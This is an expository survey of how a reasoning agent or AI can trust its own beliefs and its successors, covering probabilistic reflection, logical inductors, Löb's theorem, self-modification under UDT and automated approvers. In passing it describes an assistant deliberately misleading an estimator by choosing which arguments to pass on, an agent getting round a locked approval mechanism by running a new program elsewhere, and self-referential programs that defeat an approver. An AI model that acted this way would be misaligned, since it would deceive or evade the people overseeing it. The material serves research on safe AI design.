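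The agent still can't adopt introspection as an axiom. A coherent agent is never certain of both A and ¬A, so introspection would supply the last assumption required for the believer paradox. The agent also can't prove "everything I prove has probability 1". Since 0 = 1 has probability 0, that claim implies that the agent never proves 0 = 1, which a consistent agent can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

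Cieśliński and colleagues leave open whether the agent could prove a conditional version, in which the probability of A given "I prove A" is 1, unless "I prove A" has probability 0. With their axioms it can't, because it could then again derive its own consistency. The instance for 0 = 1 implies that "I prove 0 = 1" has probability 0, and one of the axioms makes a sentence of arithmetic certain exactly when it is true. That axiom also rules out uncertainty about arithmetic, which the railway machine needs.

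### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász allowed this uncertainty in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. They had worked on it at a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

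Ideally, for any sentence A and all fractions a and b, P(A) would lie between a and b exactly when the agent is certain that it does. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that no coherent P can satisfy this, using a sentence G equivalent to P⌜G⌝ < 1. If P(G) is below 1, the agent is certain that it is, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) is 1, the agent is certain of G, and therefore certain that P⌜G⌝ < 1, so P(G) would have to be below 1.

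The draft keeps only one direction, with strict inequalities:

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P⌜A⌝ < b) = 1

To see how this avoids the contradiction, let H be equivalent to "my probability for H is below one half", P⌜H⌝ < 0.5.

| Suppose P(H) is | The agent is then certain that | So P(H) would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | P⌜H⌝ is between 0.39 and 0.41, which makes H true | 1 |
| 0.6 | P⌜H⌝ is between 0.59 and 0.61, which makes H false | 0 |
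| 0.5 | P⌜H⌝ is between 0.49 and 0.51, which leaves H open | Possibly 0.5 |

The only stable value for P(H) is 0.5. The agent can place P⌜H⌝ in as narrow an interval around 0.5 as it likes, but it can't be certain that P⌜H⌝ is exactly 0.5, because it would then be certain that H is false. It thinks there is an even chance that P⌜H⌝ is below 0.5 by less than any fraction we can name. An observer who knows that P(H) is 0.5 can see that H is false.

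This resembles ω-inconsistency. For every n, the agent is certain that P⌜H⌝ is within 1/n of 0.5, but it assigns a probability of at most 0.5 to the statement that this holds for all n. It therefore assigns at least half of its probability to interpretations that contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones.

### Why such probabilities exist

The sentence H also illustrates the existence proof. Suppose x is a proposed value for P(H), and the agent is certain that P⌜H⌝ lies strictly between a and b whenever x does. The agent must then give H probability 1 if x is below 0.5 and probability 0 if x is above 0.5. If x is exactly 0.5, it can give H any probability from 0 to 1. Plotted against x, these probabilities form a horizontal line at 1, a vertical drop at x = 0.5 and a horizontal line at 0. The graph crosses the diagonal, where the probability given to H equals x, at 0.5.

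In the full proof, a proposal assigns a number to every sentence. Its answers are the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to the base theory and to all the true interval statements about the proposal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then shows that some proposal is one of its own answers. The theorem requires, among other things, that any mixture of two answers to a proposal also be an answer to it. This holds because if two assignments give a statement probability 1, so does any mixture of them.

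The theorem also requires that the graph have no missing points, which is why the inequalities must be strict. If a sequence of proposals approaches a value strictly between a and b, the proposals eventually lie strictly between a and b too. This can fail for a condition like "at most 0.5", because the numbers 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on approach 0.5 but are all above it.

The proof gives no algorithm for finding P, because none can exist. If a program could compute a coherent P that assigned probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, we could use it to build a consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic and decides every sentence. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser, no program can build such a theory.

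### The agent rejects the general principle

The general reflection principle is true of the agent, but according to the *Walkthrough*, the agent can't give it probability 1 without contradiction. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves a much stronger result. Let R be the sentence "my probabilities are coherent, and whenever one of them lies strictly between two fractions, I am certain that it does." Let G now be equivalent to P⌜G ∧ R⌝ < P⌜R⌝, which amounts to "given R, I am not certain of G".

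1. Suppose that R and G both hold. By G, P⌜G ∧ R⌝ is less than P⌜R⌝, so some fraction lies between them. By R, the agent is certain of this inequality, and so of G. But then P⌜G ∧ R⌝ equals P⌜R⌝, which is a contradiction.
2. R therefore implies ¬G, so P(G ∧ R) = 0.
3. Suppose P(R) > 0. Then P(G ∧ R) < P(R), and by the reflection principle the agent is certain of this. So P(G) = 1.
4. But if P(G) = 1, then P(G ∧ R) = P(R) > 0, which contradicts line 2.

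So P(R) = 0. The agent can be certain that it is coherent, but it is then also certain, wrongly, that the reflection principle fails for it. The post began as an attempt to give R a small positive probability, so that the agent could gain confidence in itself by repeatedly updating on R. The result rules this out, since updating cannot raise a probability of 0.

A reader asked whether the agent could believe a version of R that allows a small margin of error. The agent is certain of each instance of a suitable version, but the general statement is again the problem. Christiano was thought to have a proof that it fails for small margins, though nobody in the discussion had checked the details.

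### Giving up coherence, or a definite probability

In 2013, the philosopher Michael Caie drew a different conclusion from sentences like H, arguing that considerations of accuracy can favour giving up coherence. An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly can't be coherent about H, because every row of the table, including the last, then leads to a contradiction. The agent's accuracy can still be measured by the squared distance of its probabilities from the truth, which counts as 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one.

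| P(H) | P(¬H) | H is | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | True | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | False | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | False | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | False | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |

The last row is the most accurate, but its two probabilities add up to 1.5. An agent with these probabilities would consider $1.50 a fair price for a pair of tickets, one paying $1 if H is true and the other paying $1 if H is false, even though the pair is worth exactly $1. That seems too serious a flaw to accept for greater accuracy about one sentence.

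Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* applies Kripke's construction instead. Some sentences then have only a range of probabilities, which can be the whole range from 0 to 1. Introspection becomes consistent when restated with a truth predicate: if it is *true* that P⌜A⌝ is at least r, then the agent is certain that P⌜A⌝ is at least r. The restated principle does not apply where the construction leaves "P⌜A⌝ is at least r" without a truth value. But the agent also has no definite probability to act on in those cases, whereas the 2013 draft gives H a probability of 0.5.

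### Deferring to someone who knows more

An agent might trust its future beliefs instead of its present ones. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed that, on the supposition that you will later give A the probability a, you should give A that probability now:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = a) = a

The vertical bar means "given that". The principle has ordinary exceptions. For example, if you expect to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly, your future confidence is no reason to believe now that you can. Briggs shows in *Distorted Reflection* that an agent should still come close to obeying the principle if it is nearly certain that it will update its beliefs properly. Briggs also distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt. An agent that expects to update badly may be exposed to guaranteed losses, but this needn't mean that its present beliefs are incoherent.

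Van Fraassen considered the same principle uncontroversial when "later" is replaced with "now". Cieśliński and colleagues prove that this version is inconsistent with their axioms. Let L be a sentence equivalent to P⌜L⌝ < 1. Given that P⌜L⌝ = 1, L is false, so its conditional probability is 0, but the principle requires it to be 1. The principle can therefore hold only if "P⌜L⌝ = 1" has probability 0. Since "P⌜L⌝ = 1" is equivalent to ¬L, L then has probability 1. The agent has now proved that P⌜L⌝ = 1, so by necessitation "P⌜L⌝ = 1" has probability 1, which contradicts its having probability 0. The original principle also fails if the agent learns nothing in the meantime and its probabilities stay the same.

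Abram Demski, one of the authors of *Understanding Trust*, generalises van Fraassen's condition to any two sets of beliefs. P₁ *endorses* P₂ about X if

P₁(X | P₂(X) = p) = p

This is a relation between sets of beliefs, unlike the predicate E. Suppose Alice and Bob both give a coin even odds of landing heads, and then Bob sees the coin. If Alice learns that Bob is 99% sure of heads, she becomes 99% sure too, so she endorses Bob's beliefs about the coin. Demski extends the definition to choices. Alice endorses Bob as pursuing a goal if learning what Bob chose would lead her to choose the same thing in pursuit of that goal. If P₁ and P₂ are the same, the definition becomes van Fraassen's principle applied to present beliefs. An agent can therefore endorse its own beliefs about blocks, but not its beliefs about every sentence.

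One objection readers raised is that endorsement depends on the judge's own ability. If Alice plays chess better than Bob, she won't endorse his moves, even if a weaker player would. By the same reasoning, an agent with poor beliefs can endorse a future self whose beliefs are only slightly better.

The other objection is to Demski's suggestion that you rank advisers by whose answer you would still adopt after hearing the other's. This ranking need not be transitive. Suppose a careful adviser calls a coin correctly 99 times in 100, a careless one calls it correctly 3 times in 4, and a monitor reports only whether the careful adviser is wrong. If you hear both advisers, you follow the careful one. If you hear the careless adviser and the monitor, you follow the careless adviser, because the monitor's report alone gives you no information about the coin. But if you hear the careful adviser and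 the monitor, you overrule the careful adviser whenever the monitor reports an error. So the careful adviser ranks above the careless one, and the careless one ranks above the monitor, but the careful adviser doesn't rank above the monitor.

Another reader recommended a condition called *total trust*, which uses thresholds. If Alice totally trusts Bob, then for any quantity and any threshold t, learning that Bob's estimate is at least t makes her own estimate at least t. This is equivalent to Alice being willing to let Bob make all her decisions, provided she is certain he shares her basic preferences.

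### Logical inductors

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable agent can have a property much like total trust. The agent, called a *logical inductor*, revises its probabilities every day while a slow program lists the theorems of a theory. We can think of its probability for A as the price of a share that pays $1 if A is true. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy must be able to make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. Each trader's purchases must vary continuously with the prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and a program can find close enough approximations by search.

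Trading also sets the prices of paradoxical sentences. One example is the sentence "today's price of this share is below 80 cents", where the share pays out if the sentence is true. Traders buy the share if its price is clearly below 80 cents, because it is then certain to pay, and sell if the price is clearly above. Over time, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no fast trader can predict which side it will fall on.

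The self-trust theorem concerns a series of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write down quickly. For each day n, choose a threshold pₙ and a later day f(n) whose date is not too hard to compute. Then

𝔼ₙ(1(φₙ) · w) ≳ pₙ · 𝔼ₙ(w)

Here 𝔼ₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. The weight w is 0 if the inductor's probability for φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and it rises steadily to 1 over a short interval above pₙ. The sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to 0 as n grows". In words, if the inductor supposes that it will later give φₙ a probability above pₙ, it now gives φₙ a probability of at least about pₙ.

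The weight must be gradual because, with a sharp threshold, the theorem would require the inductor to defer to its later self even when it should not. For example, let φ be the sentence "on day f(n), I will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". Given that the later probability is 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor rightly gives it a conditional probability near 0.

Logical inductors also learn to make their current probability for a sentence equal to the probability they expect to give it later. This property is weaker than self-trust, since an agent could have it while giving A a probability of 0.5 and expecting to become certain of A if A is false and certain of ¬A if A is true. The self-trust theorem rules out such expectations in the long run.

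The error term weakens the theorem's guarantee, especially when later confidence is unlikely. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 20% chance that it will later be more than 95% confident that a program is safe, and the error is 0.01. The chance that it will be confident *and* the program is safe is then at least 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.18. Given later confidence, the program is therefore safe with probability at least 0.9. If the chance of later confidence is only 1%, the same error cancels the guarantee. The theorem doesn't specify how soon the error becomes small, and Garrabrant et al. concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that the known bounds are poor, so a designer can't use the theorem to determine whether the machine's trust in itself is justified today.

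Logical inductors help with Weaver's situations if the machine may act on high probabilities. For any length that a program can compute, "if A has a proof no longer than this, then A" is a theorem. Inductors learn to give a series of such theorems probabilities near 1, long before they could check the proofs. If the machine can bound the length of its assistant's proof, it can eventually rely on the report without seeing the proof. The same applies to the proof that is too long to write and to the damaged record. The inductor also learns to give a probability near 1 to the claim that no contradiction has a proof below any given computable length. But its probability for consistency without a length limit stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit, so the machine that needs that generalisation may never reach the probability it requires to act.

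### Estimates from heuristic arguments

A logical inductor learns to trust a method from the method's track record. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look instead for a program that can assess an argument on its merits, even when the argument falls short of a proof. Unlike a proof checker, which returns no verdict without a proof or disproof, this *heuristic estimator* would always return a best guess based on all the arguments it has received, and would revise the guess when it receives more.

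In most of these arguments, we presume that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². Accounting for known connections, such as the fact that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raises this estimate by about 30%. If we also treat "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" as independent, we assign probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs of primes, until we notice that one number in each pair is even.

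An estimator of this kind might be able to trust itself where a prover can't. A prover that trusts its unseen proofs needs release, so Löb's theorem applies. An estimator could estimate the average error of its own estimates as about zero, unless it had an argument that they err in one direction. That estimate is a revisable guess about an average and doesn't commit the estimator to the truth of any particular conclusion.

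Nobody can test this idea yet. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, including linearity and respect for proofs, but they know of no estimator that has all six. An assistant that chooses which valid arguments to pass on could deliberately mislead even an ideal estimator. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A valid proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse.

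### Probabilities on the checklist

| Demand | Probabilistic reflection (2013 draft) | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One sentence | Yes | Yes, since arithmetic can describe the inductor's program |
| 2. Covers the agent's own theory | No, the agent gives the general principle probability 0 if it is certain of its own coherence | Not as an assertion, but the inductor comes to defer to its later beliefs |
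| 3. No contradiction | Met | Met if the base theory is consistent |
| 4. No false arithmetic or ω-inconsistency | The agent can doubt a generalisation while being certain of every instance | Never certain of false arithmetic in the limit if the base theory is sound, but some falsehoods keep a positive probability |
| 5. Weaver's four situations | Not resolved, since no program can compute the probabilities | Three resolved to near certainty for proofs of bounded length, but with no date by which this happens |
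| 6. Ordinary reasoning | Classical | Classical, with probabilities that become coherent only in the limit |

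## Trusting a successor that reasons as the agent does

A logical inductor can defer to its later beliefs without taking any action, but building a successor is an action, and an agent needs grounds for taking it. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 model, the agent acts only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal. One available action is to build another agent with the same goal and the same proof requirement.

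### The criterion of action

Let T be the agent's theory and G the sentence "the goal is achieved". Let Do(b) mean that the agent performs the action b. The criterion is then

perform b only if T proves Do(b) → G

Suppose two registers hold whole numbers with sum 8 and product 12, and the agent may press one of two buttons. The left button pays $10 if the larger number is below 7, and the right button pays $10 if it is 7 or more. The agent's goal, G, is to receive $10. The agent proves that the numbers are 2 and 6, so it can prove Do(left) → G and press the left button.

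Suppose the agent (the parent) considers building another agent (the child) to solve the equations and press a button in its place. The parent has read the child's design, so it knows that the child reasons in T and follows the same criterion. The parent wants to prove that building the child leads to G.

1. The child will perform some action b.
2. The child acts only on a proof, so Prov⌜Do(b) → G⌝.
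3. Do(b) → G.
4. G, from lines 1 and 3.

Line 3 follows from line 2 only if the parent holds that T is sound, at least for sentences of this kind. That assumption is an instance of release, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves Do(b) → G. The parent could solve the equations itself and check the child's choice, but then it wouldn't need the child. Demski and colleagues call the missing requirement the Vingean Principle: a parent must be able to trust a child by reasoning about its general properties, even when it can't predict the child's actions.

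The parent could reason in a stronger theory that proves T sound, but if each successor reasons in a theory lower in the tower than its parent's, the chain of agents is always finite.

### Counting down from a number that may not exist

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to make the chain of agents endless. As Weaver describes them, both let each agent justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

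One way is to count down from a number that nobody expects to exist, the code of a contradiction in ZFC. Let C₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let Cₖ₊₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Cₖ is consistent. The nth agent reasons in Tₙ, which is Peano arithmetic plus this axiom:

If x is the smallest code of a proof of 0 = 1 in ZFC, then Cₓ₋ₙ is consistent.

If ZFC is consistent, there is no such x, and the axiom is trivially true. But Tₙ can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so it has to consider both cases when it reasons about the next agent's theory:

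- Suppose ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves every axiom of Tₙ₊₁, so Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
- Suppose ZFC is inconsistent, and x is the smallest code of a contradiction. The axiom of Tₙ says that Cₓ₋ₙ is consistent. The axiom of Tₙ₊₁ now amounts to "Cₓ₋ₙ₋₁ is consistent", which is an axiom of Cₓ₋ₙ. So Tₙ₊₁ proves nothing that Cₓ₋ₙ doesn't, and it is consistent.

Each theory therefore proves that the next is consistent. That is enough for a goal such as "two conflicting signals are never green together", because a consistent theory proves a sentence of this form only if the sentence is true. The theories grow weaker along the chain, but they all contain Peano arithmetic.

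The theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay doesn't rule out this chain. It applies when arithmetic can prove, for all n at once, that each theory in the series proves that the next is consistent. For this chain, arithmetic proves this only for each particular n, after checking that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZFC.

The other construction gives every agent the same axioms, which mention a countdown κ without fixing its value. An agent whose countdown is at κ trusts proofs made with the countdown at κ − 1. Since no proof depends on the value of κ, the child can reason the same way its parent did.

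Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded these as technical devices that only partly address the underlying puzzles of rational coherence. The first chain shows why it would be odd to build a rational agent this way. Suppose an agent in the chain comes to accept that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove the consistency of any child whose theory contains Peano arithmetic and this belief, so it can trust a child only if the child doesn't share the belief.

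### Weaver's unspecified number of assertibility operators

Weaver gives all the agents the same theory but varies what they have to prove. The theory has the assertibility predicate, so it proves that all its own theorems are assertible. It also has constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ..., with the axiom κₙ = κₙ₊₁ + 1 for each n. The first agent, M₁, may perform an action only if it proves that the action makes G assertible κ₁ times over. If κ₁ were 2, M₁ would have to prove that the action makes it assertible that G is assertible. M₂ has the same rule with κ₂ in place of κ₁, and so on down the chain.

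M₁ can justify activating M₂ as follows.

1. If M₁ activates M₂, then M₂ performs some action b.
2. M₂ acts only on a proof, so the theory proves "if M₂ performs b, then G is assertible κ₂ times over".
3. This conditional is assertible, because everything provable is.
4. "M₂ performs b" is assertible, by capture.
5. It is assertible that G is assertible κ₂ times over, from lines 3 and 4 by distribution.
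6. G is assertible κ₁ times over, because κ₁ = κ₂ + 1.

Line 3 replaces the step that needed release, and the theory can prove it. This adds one layer of assertibility, and M₁'s rule permits exactly one more layer than M₂'s. By capture, a sentence with fewer layers implies the same sentence with more, so the later agents seem to have stricter rules. Weaver replies that the rules are effectively equivalent because the constants have no definite values.

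The constants can't all be ordinary natural numbers, since those can't keep decreasing forever. The axioms are still consistent if the base theory is, because each proof uses only finitely many of them, and we can satisfy those by making κ₁ large enough. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number" and concedes that this solution, like Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's, has a nonstandard flavour.

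This also weakens the safety guarantee. If the base theory is sound, the original guarantee rules out proofs of false arithmetic statements under any definite number of layers of assertibility. Weaver assumes that a version of this guarantee holds for the extended theory. But κ₁ is not a definite number, so the guarantee doesn't show that G is true when M₁ has proved it assertible κ₁ times over.

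Line 1 is another weak point. M₁ has to know that M₂ will do something, and Weaver suggests goals for which this is easy to arrange, for instance by counting an exhaustive but unsuccessful search as an acceptable outcome. But activating M₃ also counts as doing something. If every agent just activates the next, each can have a valid justification while none ever works towards the goal. This failure, called the procrastination paradox, matters for goals that someone has to bring about, such as finishing a new signalling program, and much less for a goal like never causing a collision.

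### An implementation in a theorem prover

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented part of the unspecified countdown idea in software. HOL, or higher-order logic, is the basis of a family of programs that help people write proofs and check every step. Kumar and others had already described HOL inside one of these programs, HOL4, which gave them an outer and an inner copy of the logic. They had also proved in the outer copy that everything provable in the inner copy is true in all of the inner copy's models.

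To get from there to release, the outer logic needs a model in which each inner sentence means the same as its outer counterpart. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that builds such a model for any sentence φ that meets certain restrictions. It works up from the smallest parts of φ, proving for each part a theorem that matches the inner meaning to the outer one. The final theorem has the form "if the inner copy proves φ, then φ". The program can produce this theorem even when φ is false, in which case the theorem implies that the inner copy doesn't prove φ.

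By Gödel's second theorem, this requires an extra assumption. The outer logic assumes that an inaccessible cardinal exists, and the inner proof of φ is not allowed to use that assumption. After one use of the principle, the inner logic is therefore weaker than the outer one, as in the tower of theories.

*Model polymorphism* makes repeated use possible. Fallenstein and Kumar's example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let Card(t) mean, roughly, that there are t inaccessible cardinals, one inside another. The system installs v only with a proof of

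for every t, if Card(t), then Safe(t, v)

To check the initial version v₀, we first verify that it behaves safely before any update. For t + 1 updates, we need Safe(t, v) for every v that v₀ would install. The reflection principle supplies this if we assume Card(t + 1):

1. The inner copy proves "for every t, if Card(t), then Safe(t, v)", since v₀ installs nothing else.
2. Card(t + 1) gives the outer logic a model of the inner copy in which Card(t) holds.
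3. Safe(t, v) is true in that model, by line 1, and so it is true outside the model.

The child's proof needs one fewer cardinal than this one, but the child also has one fewer update to make. Because t is a variable, v₀ and v can meet the same requirement, and v can use the same argument about its own successors. Someone at the top level still has to assume Card(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this holds if a Mahlo cardinal exists. That is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal, though set theorists often study it.

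The program that builds the models has about 1,800 lines of code and another 1,000 lines of supporting proof. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work was partly a test of whether theory alone gives a good idea of where the engineering problems lie. It didn't, because the most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one symbol apply to many types of object.

This work did not produce a self-modifying system. Fallenstein and Kumar left that for the future, and MIRI announced toy agents as the next goal. Kumar's team then tried to prove a theorem about agents in Botworld, a small simulated environment. In 2019, Kumar described work on a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a "massive undertaking", according to Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*. The team had built much of the necessary infrastructure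 and better understood what the proof and a prototype agent would require.

### Expected utility instead of proof

Demski and colleagues drop the demand for proof and ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to modify itself.

Many agents would modify themselves. For example, suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, such an agent would want to modify itself so that it pays.

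Demski and colleagues therefore study *updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Here it pays the $10. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for each possible observation. The earlier UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately and is uncertain about its other choices.

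A self-modifying action forces the agent to act in a certain way after other observations. For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. If π makes a robot rewire itself, then under eff(π) the robot only pretends to rewire itself and behaves afterwards as the rewired robot would.

The first assumption, *Policy Fairness*, is that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. The environment may penalise an agent for walking east, but not for the kind of processor it runs on. Without some assumption of this kind, the environment could penalise agents for leaving themselves unmodified.

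**Theorem 1.** Given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy.

*Proof.* Let π be a self-modifying policy. The policies π and eff(π) have the same outward behaviour, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Since eff(π) does not self-modify, π is not strictly better than every policy that does not self-modify.

We learn little about trust from this theorem, because a single calculation fixes every choice and no part of the agent has to rely on another. UDT 1.0 is a better test, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and presses again, knowing each time which press it is making. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, red is worth $5 and green is worth nothing, so it presses red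 both times. The agent would prefer to modify itself if it could press green and also force the other press to be green, because it would then get $10.

The second assumption, *Policy Coordination*, excludes such traps. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then switching to any one of its actions alone is at least as good as keeping the actual action. The button example violates this, since pressing green twice is the better policy but switching only one press to green makes things worse.

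**Theorem 2.** Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action.

*Proof.* Let π be the agent's actual policy, and suppose that after some observation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the others. Then π prescribes a self-modifying action after that observation.

1. eff(π) is as good as π overall, by Policy Fairness.
2. So the action that eff(π) prescribes after this observation is at least as good as the one that π prescribes, by Policy Coordination.
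3. But eff(π) prescribes an action that is not self-modifying, which contradicts the strict preference.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this result too. The theorem was supposed to explain why the agent could believe that its own decisions are good, but the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that they are.

Their later theorems have the agent reason about how it decides. One version uses five assumptions:

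| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | A self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation and can't force a further self-modification. |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action is worth as much as its harmless imitation would be if the agent were going to take the forced action anyway. |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by its own rule, though it needn't know what it will choose. |
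| Faith in Argmax | The agent expects "whichever action maximises expected utility" to be at least as good as any particular action it can name. |
| Naive Action Coordination | The agent is certain that learning one of its actions wouldn't change which other action is best. |

Suppose a self-modifying action would force the agent to do c after observation o. Fine-Grained Fairness implies that this action is worth as much as its imitation together with doing c after o. Faith in Argmax implies that this combination is worth no more than the imitation together with doing whatever turns out to be best after o. The two remaining assumptions imply that the agent already expects to do whatever is best, so the imitation alone is worth just as much, and the agent gains nothing by modifying itself. Demski and colleagues prefer a version with slightly different assumptions about argmax and coordination,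 but the argument has the same structure.

The agent now trusts choices it can't predict, as the Vingean Principle requires. But it relies on Faith in Argmax to get from "my later self will choose by this rule" to "the choice will be good", just as the parent with the registers relied on release. Faith in Argmax is an inequality between expectations, so Löb's theorem doesn't forbid it, but it is still demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent also needs expectations about its own expectations. The approach in the 2013 draft on probabilistic reflection might make those consistent, but no program can compute its probabilities.

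Logical inductors are computable, but they create a new problem for UDT. Their early beliefs can be almost anything, so an agent that does what it would have committed to at the start may be acting on nonsense. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research-mentoring programme MATS, says that Demski has since made perfecting decision theory a lower priority. His newer project models human scientific and philosophical progress as one inductor and progress in AI as another, to study when one should trust the other.

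### Can part of the design stay fixed?

A designer might avoid most of this by not letting the agent change the part of itself that approves changes. Fallenstein and Kumar describe this option for their operating system. The system installs an update only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe until the next replacement, and a simple text comparison shows that the new version has the same replacement mechanism or none. The designer has to establish only once that the proof checker is correct and that its logic can be trusted, and can use a stronger theory to do so. The system never has to prove anything about its own soundness. Installing an update becomes an exception to the criterion of action, allowed because the designer has approved the procedure.

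Weaver suggests a similar restriction for a machine that builds a second agent. If the second agent may prove theorems but not act, the only problem left is that of the assistant's report, which the assertibility predicate resolves. The corresponding restriction on a machine that rewrites itself would limit which parts of its code it may change.

Current AI systems also have fixed parts, since people choose the program that trains them. Some researchers therefore doubt that anyone needs a general theory of self-trust to make powerful systems safe. Others answer that a fixed training program doesn't settle what the trained system will do, because designers can't rule out that the system has learned to pursue its own goals and has its own views about what to build next.

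A fixed checker also has a drawback when a better one becomes available. Fallenstein and Kumar point to Milawa, a theorem prover that lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the new one accepts only what the old one could already prove. This permits faster checkers but never a stronger logic. They propose requiring a proof that the new checker is sound, which would permit a stronger logic but would again require reflection.

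*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that machine-checked proofs now make self-modifying programs manageable. Anyone, including a language model, may propose a change, but must supply evidence that a small trusted "gate" can check. In the paper's main example, the program is an interpreter that can change how it applies functions. The gate accepts a change only if it comes with a Lean-checked proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It accepts a rule that multiplies numbers when one is applied to others, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

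The gate's own rules can change too, but only through another gate one level up. This allows far more than a single locked mechanism and leaves less fixed, but Amin still relies on the proof-checking kernel throughout and lists the theory of repeated reflection as an open question.

A small fixed part seems the better choice when designers control every way the agent can produce a successor. Locking the agent's own code doesn't give them that control if the agent can also write a new program and run it on another computer. To cover that case, the designers must also apply the check to the agent's ordinary actions, and the check must detect which of those actions amount to building a successor.

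## Approving programs automatically when the program can refer to the approver

A program that checks an agent's successors has to return a verdict in time for the agent to act, but a search for a proof may never end. Suppose instead that endorsement is the verdict of an approver, a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed program. Self-reference still causes trouble, because the proposed program can run the approver on its own text and act on the verdict.

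### A program that reconstructs its own text

A program doesn't need access to its own file to do this. The following line of Python prints the number of characters in its own text, which is 51:

```
s = 's = %r; print(len(s %% s))'; print(len(s % s))
```

The variable `s` holds a template for the whole line. The expression `s % s` replaces `%r` in the template with a quoted copy of the template and turns `%%` into `%`. The result is exactly the line above. The diagonal lemma uses the same trick when it puts a formula's name into the formula.

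We can replace `len` with any other calculation, by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938. For every computable transformation f of program texts, there is a program e that behaves exactly as f(e) does. To construct e, we write a program that rebuilds its own text, applies f to that text and runs the result.

### No approver is right about every update

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, apply the recursion theorem to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. They give a program p the score J(p) = 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and J(p) = 0 otherwise. A program q improves on p if J(q) > J(p). An approver V takes both programs and always halts with a verdict. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. Their first theorem is that no approver is both:

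1. Let p be a program that outputs 0 on input 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that, on input 0, computes V(p, q) and then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.
3. Since V always halts, q halts on input 0.
4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0. So J(q) = 0, q is not an improvement, and V is not sound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1. So J(q) = 1, q is an improvement, and V is not complete.

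The program q resembles the liar sentence, but it causes no contradiction. V is simply wrong about q.

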